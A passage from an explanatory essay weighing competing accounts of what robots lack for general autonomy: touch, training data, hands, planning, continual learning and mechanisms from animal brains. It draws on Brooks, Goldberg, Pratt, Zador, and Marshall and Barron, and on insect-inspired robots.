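A much harder test would be to leave a robot in an unfamiliar home for a month with 30 varied chores a day, or 900 in all. If it needed rescuing in 1 per cent of them, someone would have to come about nine times. To have a 90 per cent chance of getting through the month without a rescue, it could need rescuing in no more than about one chore in 8,500.

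## Competing explanations of what robots still lack

A robot that drops a glass in an unfamiliar kitchen may have clumsy hands, no sense of touch, too little training or no way to plan around an accident. Or it may lack some mechanism that all self-reliant animals have but engineers haven't discovered. Only the last explanation gives brain science a special role, and even then engineers might find the mechanism without studying the brain.

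Scientific American's *Why Humanoid Robots Still Can’t Survive in the Real World* compares the job of a general-purpose humanoid to carrying a bowl of soup across a messy bedroom in the dark, where every movement requires a new adjustment. The comparison describes the difficulty well, but it doesn't explain what robots lack that lets people cope with it.

A person can test a robot's body and sensors by controlling it remotely. If the chore goes well, they are good enough and the robot needs a better policy. If the person fails too, a better policy may not be enough. NEO was slow and clumsy even with a person in control, so its policy was not its only problem.

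### Touch

People feel much more than pressure with their hands. In his 2025 essay on humanoids, Brooks cites an estimate of 17,000 touch receptors in the hairless skin of one hand, including about 1,000 at the tip of each finger. Some respond to gentle indentation, which lets a person make out shapes and textures. Others pick up the tiny vibrations of an object starting to slip. Sensors in the muscles and tendons add information about stretch and force. A robot that relies on cameras can notice a slipping cup only once the cup has visibly moved.

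His most vivid evidence is a pair of videos from Roland Johansson's laboratory at Umeå University in Sweden. In one, a woman takes a match from a box and lights it in seven seconds. In the other, she tries again with numbed fingertips. She fumbles at the box, fails to pick up a match that has fallen on the table and struggles to turn another the right way round. She eventually lights one, but takes about four times as long.

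Brooks concludes that Figure and Tesla, which planned to train humanoids largely on videos of people's hands, were collecting the wrong data. He expects the first profitable use of humanoids with even minimal dexterity to be more than ten years away. He has a commercial interest, because his company makes wheeled warehouse robots. He complains that investors ask why anyone would bother with them when humanoids are coming.

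The match test is weak evidence because the woman had relied on her fingertips all her life and then suddenly lost the feeling in them. A system that learned without touch from the start might find another way. One reader raised this objection in a comment on the essay, and another mentioned a law clerk who was born without a sense of touch and lives independently. Brooks replied that the clerk's dexterity is very different from what factory work or nursing requires. He added that a person without touch cannot reach into a bag, tell the unseen objects apart and pull out the right one. That is true, but a lot of housework involves objects that are in plain view.

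Surgeons provide better evidence about work they can see. Until 2024 the da Vinci surgical robot gave them no direct sense of force, yet they used it for millions of operations, cutting and stitching while they watched a magnified three-dimensional picture. Their success shows that pictures contain enough information for some very delicate work, but it doesn't prove that a robot could learn to do the same, because the surgeons were highly trained people. Physical Intelligence's robots, working without force sensors, have since managed tasks such as turning a key, though not reliably.

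Touch still helps robots handle objects. In 2025 Zihang Zhao, Yixin Zhu and colleagues described a robot hand with touch sensors over 70 per cent of its surface, fine enough to resolve a tenth of a millimetre. In 600 trials, the hand performed significantly better on complicated grasping tasks with touch information than without. Amazon's Vulcan, which is already used in warehouses, senses how hard it is pushing. In October 2025 Figure itself announced a humanoid whose fingertips, it says, can detect a weight of three grams. Researchers are also adding touch to vision-language-action models, the subject of a talk listed in Robohub's *What's coming up at IROS2025*.

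These results support the idea that touch improves dexterity, but not the idea that a lack of touch explains most of robots' failures. If robots with good touch sensors were no more reliable in unfamiliar kitchens than robots with cameras alone, Brooks would need another explanation.

He does ask for an understanding of touch. He writes that it is "probably dumb" to expect to teach dexterity without understanding what makes up touch, or being able to measure, store and replay it. This is similar to what the Wright brothers needed to know about lift. Engineers can learn which signals at the skin matter by experimenting with sensors, even if nobody knows what the brain does with those signals.

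### Training data

Ken Goldberg, the Berkeley roboticist who dismissed as science fiction the idea that humanoids would be in laboratories within three years, thinks robots lack training data. In a 2025 article in *Science Robotics*, he estimated that a person would need about 100,000 years to read the text used to train a large language model. He called the difference between that amount of text and the data available for training robots the "100,000-year data gap".

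The estimate is easy to reproduce. Meta trained its Llama 3 models on about 15 trillion tokens, which is roughly 11 trillion words. A person who read 238 words a minute, day and night, would need

11.25 trillion ÷ 238 ÷ 60 ≈ 790 million hours ≈ 90,000 years

Robot companies have far less. In November 2025 the American company Generalist AI said it had trained a model on 270,000 hours of recorded object handling, or about 31 years, and was adding 10,000 hours a week. At that rate it would need about 1,500 years to reach 790 million hours. If its collection doubled every year instead, it would take less than twelve years.

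In *Are Transformers Truly Foundational for Robotics?*, the roboticist James Marshall and the neuroscientist Andrew Barron argue that each further improvement is likely to require exponentially more data. They also point out that a simulator only replaces laboratory time with computer time, although they accept that computer time is easier to increase.

But an hour of reading is not equivalent to an hour of handling objects. A reader takes in about 14,000 words an hour, while a robot's cameras can record millions of numbers a second, most of them nearly unchanged from a moment earlier. The variety of the data may also matter more than the total amount. In 2024 Fanqi Lin, Yang Gao and colleagues found that policies improved predictably as the demonstrations covered more places and objects. Four people collected enough data in one afternoon for policies on two tasks to succeed about 90 per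 cent of the time in new places with new objects. An afternoon's work by four people is a small fraction of 100,000 years, but it covered only two tasks, and a long chore requires much higher reliability at each step.

Videos of people could provide much more variety. In December 2025 Physical Intelligence reported that training on human videos roughly doubled its robots' performance in situations that the robot data did not cover. The benefit appeared only in models that had already trained on varied robot data, which suggests that videos will become more useful as robot data grows. Goldberg doubts that online videos can close the gap, because it is hard to recover exact three-dimensional movements from a flat picture. Brooks objects to videos because they don't record forces.

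Goldberg proposes using conventional engineering to make robots useful enough to sell, then collecting data while they work. A fleet of 100,000 robots working eight hours a day would record 790 million hours of data in less than three years. The hard part is making robots that 100,000 customers want before that data exists. A fleet that only sorted parcels would also record very little about kitchens.

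The data explanation does not easily account for children. A four-year-old who is awake twelve hours a day has had about 17,500 hours of experience, less than the tens of thousands of hours Physical Intelligence has used. Yet many children that age can put on a coat and open a container they have never seen before. Either they inherit a great deal or they learn more from each hour than robots do. More data might make up for that difference, but a lack of data would not be the whole explanation. Goldberg's explanation would be wrong if robots still failed just as often in new homes after their data had grown a hundredfold in both variety and hours.

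### Hands, batteries and falls

The most common robot hand is still a pair of parallel jaws, a design from the mid-1960s. According to Brooks, the German company Schunk sells more than 1,000 varieties of such grippers, but nobody has made jointed fingers strong and durable enough for industrial work. A robot whose fingers broke every few weeks could not look after itself for long, however good its control policy was.

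Simple grippers can do a lot under human control, though. In 2024 Zipeng Fu, Tony Zhao and Chelsea Finn at Stanford University presented Mobile ALOHA, a wheeled robot with two arms and two-fingered grippers that cost about $32,000. A person steering its arms could cook a meal, do laundry and vacuum. After training on about 50 demonstrations of each task, the robot could do some chores by itself, such as frying a shrimp. The hardware was the same in both cases, so it cannot explain why the robot did less on its own.

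Having a person steer a robot can also show whether its hardware is the limitation. If skilled operators can easily fasten a shirt button with a particular hand, the hand is not what prevents the robot from doing it alone. If they can't, no amount of training is likely to help until someone builds a better hand or better sensors.

The roboticist Bram Vanderborght thinks engineers have to improve sensors, motors and AI together to make robots that can feel, adjust their force and learn by doing. Investors put $40.7 billion into robotics companies in 2025, or 9 per cent of all venture capital, and he expects the money to speed up development. But he does not expect humanoids to become universal assistants very quickly.

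Batteries limit how long a mobile robot can work, but they explain little about what it can do. A fixed arm plugged into the wall still cannot cook an unfamiliar recipe.

Falls are a more serious problem for humanoids. People walk on springy legs and store energy in their tendons from one step to the next. Today's humanoids are stiff, and they balance by using powerful motors to put a lot of energy into their legs quickly. If the robot falls anyway, its legs may swing hard into whatever is nearby. Brooks advises people to stay at least three metres from a full-sized humanoid while it walks.

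He warns against drawing comfort from small humanoids that seem safe. If a designer doubles every dimension of a robot, its mass increases eightfold, and Brooks says it needs eight times as much energy to move in the same way. The energy of a fall grows even faster, because the robot's weight also drops from twice the height:

energy of fall = mass × gravity × height

Eight times the mass and twice the height give 16 times the energy.

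A reader who appears to work for Agility Robotics replied that the company can keep its robots in separate work areas for now. The reader said a 24-month plan for a humanoid that could safely leave those areas was conservative, but Brooks advised against expecting it soon. But safety determines where people will allow a robot to work, not how well it can work alone, so a humanoid could have general autonomy and still be too dangerous to stand beside.

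### Planning, and learning after training

Gill Pratt, who heads the Toyota Research Institute, explains what robots still lack using the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's distinction between fast and slow thinking. In a 2025 interview with IEEE Spectrum, he compared today's learned robot behaviour to fast thinking, which reacts to familiar patterns. Slow thinking would let a robot use a world model to imagine the results of several actions before choosing one. Pratt thinks engineers have not yet achieved this.

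The difference matters most when something unusual happens. A robot that finds a glass bowl balanced on a pile of plates may have no similar recording to copy. With a good world model, it could predict that pulling out the bottom plate would make the bowl fall, and move the bowl first.

Brooks similarly criticizes policies that choose a robot's next action from what it senses now. He thinks people often follow a plan and use touch to adjust how they carry it out. A robot would therefore have to learn both the plan and the adjustments.

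Some robots already have parts of this. π0.7 divides a chore into subtasks and generates an image of the next goal, and Meta's V-JEPA 2 compares the predicted results of different movements. But V-JEPA 2 needed about 16 seconds to plan each action, which is too slow to catch a bowl. Engineers can try to make these predictions faster and more accurate without studying brains. Pratt's explanation would be wrong if a robot that only reacted to familiar patterns handled unfamiliar accidents as well as one that planned.

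Even a robot that plans well may be unable to learn from its own experience. In *Why AI Systems Don't Learn and What to Do about It* (2026), Emmanuel Dupoux, Yann LeCun and Jitendra Malik argue that AI systems depend on people to choose their data and organise their training, and learn very little once in use. They propose a system with one part that learns by watching, another that learns by acting, and a third that switches between them. They base this design on how children and animals learn, which researchers can study through behaviour as well as through the brain.

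Fellous and colleagues contrast the many timescales on which animals learn with the two stages of a large language model. An animal gets used to a noise within seconds and adapts its movements over hours. A language model is trained for a long time, and then its weights stay fixed while people use it. Training it further tends to damage what it learned before, because the same weights serve old and new tasks. People form new memories every day, and sleep helps them do so with little harm to older ones.

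A household robot would benefit from this ability, since it should need to find out only once that a drawer sticks. But it may not have to change its network's weights to remember the drawer, because it could write a note in a separate memory and read it the next time. New physical skills are harder to write down, but a company can teach them by collecting recordings from many robots, mixing them with older data and retraining the policy every few weeks. Physical Intelligence's robots improved through practice in a similar way, although people had to judge their attempts.

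If a robot with fixed weights handled several months of varied chores in an unfamiliar home, that would show that general autonomy does not require animal-like continual learning.

### Mechanisms known only from brains

The neuroscientist Anthony Zador thinks engineers underestimate how hard it is to build a machine that pursues goals over long periods. In The Transmitter's *NeuroAI and the hidden complexity of agency*, he calls this ability agency and uses the example of a mouse that raids a pantry day after day. The mouse has to balance hunger against danger, remember where the food is and change its plans when someone moves it. Zador suspects that the hardest thing to explain will be how competing goals together produce behaviour, rather than what each part of the brain does.

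Zador compares agency with vision. After Hubel and Wiesel found neurons that respond to edges, computer scientists tried to build vision systems from separate programs for finding edges, judging shapes from shading and detecting motion. The programs failed when the lighting changed or one object partly hid another. He expects that joining separate modules for perception, planning and action will likewise fail to produce purposeful behaviour.

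Zador's warning about separate modules is reasonable, but the history of computer vision is also evidence against the need for more brain science. Engineers built good vision systems by training large networks, while the later stages of animal vision remained unexplained. Zador acknowledges that those systems succeeded and says people still debate how much understanding came from them. Engineers could likewise build robots with agency before anyone explains how brains produce it.

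In a statement for Fellous and colleagues, Zador lists other problems that animals have solved and machines have not, including energy use, learning from few examples and dexterous movement. He writes that even the simplest animals live autonomously for years, but many don't live that long. The worm *C. elegans*, for example, usually lives for about three weeks, though it feeds itself and avoids harm without help throughout its life.

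In 2023 Zador and 26 colleagues, including Jeff Hawkins and Yann LeCun, proposed an "embodied Turing test" to measure progress. Alan Turing's original test was whether a machine could pass for a person in a written conversation. The embodied version compares an artificial animal with a real one. An artificial beaver might have to build a dam, and an artificial squirrel to jump through trees. Researchers could start with simple animals and work up to more complicated ones.

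Zador and his colleagues called for a large investment in research that combines neuroscience and AI because they thought it would help machines pass the embodied Turing test. But the test measures only behaviour, so a robot beaver that learned to build dams entirely through trial and error in a simulator would pass. Its success would be strong evidence against the view that engineers need more neuroscience.

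Michael Stryker, a neurobiologist at the University of California, San Francisco, writes in his statement for Fellous and colleagues that neurobiologists are "still clueless" about how the human brain represents symbols and understands other people's minds. This supports the ignorance premise only for those two abilities, and a robot could tidy a house without matching people at either. Stryker recommends robotics as a way towards real AI, because robots have to deal with time, space and objects that still exist when nobody is looking at them. He therefore expects robot builders to help solve the problem instead of waiting for neuroscientists.

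Joe Paton, another neuroscientist who contributed a statement, holds a view closer to Zador's. He wants large computer models of behaviour that must meet the same demands as animals, such as acting in real time and learning from few examples. He thinks these models could lead to robots that can separate an egg or support a frail person. He doubts that larger datasets alone will be enough, and would combine theory and biological knowledge with training on tasks and data.

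Marshall and Barron make the most detailed case for copying brains. A bee can fly without practice and needs only about twenty minutes of flight around the hive before it can navigate well. They estimate from the fruit fly connectome that a bee's brain has fewer than half a billion synapses. The language models they discuss have between 8 billion and 405 billion weights and need powerful processors.

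Marshall and Barron attribute the bee's efficiency to the structure of its brain, which has separate regions for smell, sight, memory and direction, each suited to the information it handles. For example, directions form a circle, and part of the insect brain represents them that way. A transformer starts with many copies of the same general-purpose block and has to learn such regularities from data. Marshall and Barron argue that the trained transformer matches patterns without reasoning from a model of the world, so it will be unreliable in situations its training didn't cover and people will have to supervise it.

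Current robot models are closer in size to a bee's brain than the largest language models are. π0.7, which follows written instructions and folds laundry, has about 5 billion weights, only about ten times the upper estimate for the bee's synapses. This comparison is rough because a synapse and a weight are not equivalent. Engineers have also begun to give transformer-based robots world models, which weakens the claim that such robots cannot have them. The bee's faster learning and lower energy use are much harder to dismiss.

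Marshall and Barron accept that nobody can repeat hundreds of millions of years of evolution on a computer, but they argue that scientists can instead study the finished brain and copy what it does. This would save an enormous amount of trial and error if scientists could work out what to copy. But a finished brain is not easy to copy. The wiring of *C. elegans* has been public for forty years, and nobody has yet used it to build a complete working worm.

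Mobile ALOHA and the surgical robots can do much more when a human brain directs them, which is the best evidence that control is what robots lack. But that evidence does not show how engineers must improve control. They might copy a mechanism from a brain, discover one themselves, or train a larger network on more varied experience. A lack of brain science could therefore explain the gap, but there is no good reason yet to prefer that explanation to the others.

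### Robots built on insect circuits

If understanding the brain is the best way to make robots autonomous, robots that copy brains should do unusually well. Engineers have built several that copy insects.

In the 1990s Barbara Webb built a wheeled robot that copied the way a female cricket finds a singing male. It had two microphones for ears and turned towards the side whose simulated neuron responded first. With the right timing, this simple arrangement could recognise the song and steer towards it. The robot also showed biologists that a cricket might not need separate circuits for the two jobs.

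In 2019 Julien Dupeyroux, Julien Serres and Stéphane Viollet presented AntBot, a six-legged robot that finds its way home like a desert ant. It used the pattern of polarised light in the sky as a compass and estimated distance from its steps and the movement of the ground beneath it. After wandering outdoors for several metres, it returned with an average error of less than 1 per cent of the distance it had walked.

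In 2024 Tom van Dijk, Christophe De Wagter and Guido de Croon of Delft University of Technology took the idea further, describing a 56-gram drone that retraced routes of up to 100 metres. It stored compressed panoramic pictures on the way out. On the way back, it estimated its movement to get near the place where it had taken each picture, then moved until its view matched the picture. Each match removed the error that had built up in its movement estimate since the last one. The drone needed less than 20 bytes of memory per metre, so a 100-metre route took up less space than a page of text.

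The Sheffield company Opteran sells navigation software that it says is derived from insect brains. It has announced a partnership with Safelog, a German maker of warehouse vehicles, and tests with Airbus for future Mars rovers. These announcements show commercial interest, but they are not published comparisons with rival systems.

Marshall is Opteran's Founder Science Officer and owns shares in the company, and Barron is an unpaid member of its academic advisory board. Both declare these ties in their article, which reports no results from insect-inspired robots. Marshall also co-wrote de Croon's 2022 review, *Insect-inspired AI for autonomous robots*. These ties are a reason to want independent tests of their claim that insects offer a better foundation than transformers, though they don't make the biology wrong.

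The published robots support a narrower claim, that insect circuits can save a great deal of weight, memory and energy in navigation, where biologists understand the circuits best. Other robots already navigate by conventional methods, so the insect circuits have made an existing ability more efficient. None of these machines chooses between many goals for weeks or handles varied objects. An insect-inspired robot that survived outdoors for a month, finding its own energy and avoiding damage, would support Marshall and Barron's argument much more strongly. If a robot controlled by large trained networks did this first, at a similar weight and power, their argument would be much weaker.

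### What sceptical roboticists actually say

Many roboticists doubt that humanoids will soon do most human work, and they seldom mention brain science as the reason. Roboticists debated the question at IROS 2025, a large robotics conference held in Hangzhou, China, from 19 to 25 October (Han, Guo and Wang, 2026, *Advancing the Human–Robot Frontiers Through Global Collaboration*). According to Robohub, the motion was "Humanoids Will Soon Replace Most Human Workers: True or False?" Goldberg chaired the debate, and *Science Robotics* published a report on it in 2026.

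Nautilus' *Are Humanoid Robots the End of Human Work?* gives the deadline as 2050. It reports that 80 per cent of the 3,000 people attending voted no before the debate, and that the majority was even larger afterwards. Galileo's *I robot umanoidi non ci possono rubare, ancora, il lavoro* reports that about 90 per cent of researchers reject the idea, but doesn't specify when they voted.

Most of the experts in Gestión's *¿Pueden los robots humanoides reemplazar a los humanos para 2050?* agreed that robots need much more research before they can match human dexterity in fine work. Some speakers also said that robots are expensive and lack people's social skills and adaptability. Others expected robots to take over most work and leave people free for more meaningful activities.

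Andra Keay of Silicon Valley Robotics said that electricity and the internet had not changed overall employment much, and she expected humanoids to create jobs too. Galileo reports that Yu Sun expected better sensors, artificial muscles and learning methods, but doubted that these would enable robots to understand complex situations and make decisions in them. His doubt comes closest to a claim that robots lack brain mechanisms, but the report does not present neuroscience as the remedy.

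The vote is only indirect evidence about general autonomy. A robot could be fully autonomous and still cost more than a worker, and a company could replace workers with robots that still need remote help. The voters knew the technology well, but specialists can be too optimistic or too pessimistic. Holson, for example, had expected it to be much longer before robots could do his household tasks.

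Nautilus asked Goldberg whether robotics researchers might share a blind spot. He said no, because they work with robots and know their limits. He said humanoids still can't tie a sneaker or chop vegetables. Google DeepMind had shown a pair of robot arms tying shoelaces in 2024, after training on thousands of demonstrations. The arms were not a humanoid, and one laboratory task is far from general dexterity, but the example shows that lists of what robots can't do can quickly become outdated.

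| Who | What robots mainly lack | Must engineers understand the brain first? |
|---|---|---|
| Brooks | Touch, better hands and safer legs | No, but they must understand touch |
| Goldberg | Data and dexterity | No |
| Pratt | Planning with a world model | No |
| Dupoux, LeCun and Malik | The ability to keep learning by themselves | No, but children and animals offer a design |
| Zador | A way to balance competing goals | They will probably need insights from animals |
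| Stryker | A general model of the world | No, robotics may lead the way |
| Marshall and Barron | Specialised structure like an insect's | No, but they consider it the best route |

Zador comes closest to endorsing the necessity premise. He writes in The Transmitter that autonomous AI will "likely require leveraging insights from natural agents". But an insight can be much less than an explanation of a whole brain. Fukushima needed only two facts about a cat's visual cortex to design his network, and van Dijk's drone uses the general idea of matching remembered views, as insects do, without copying their neurons.
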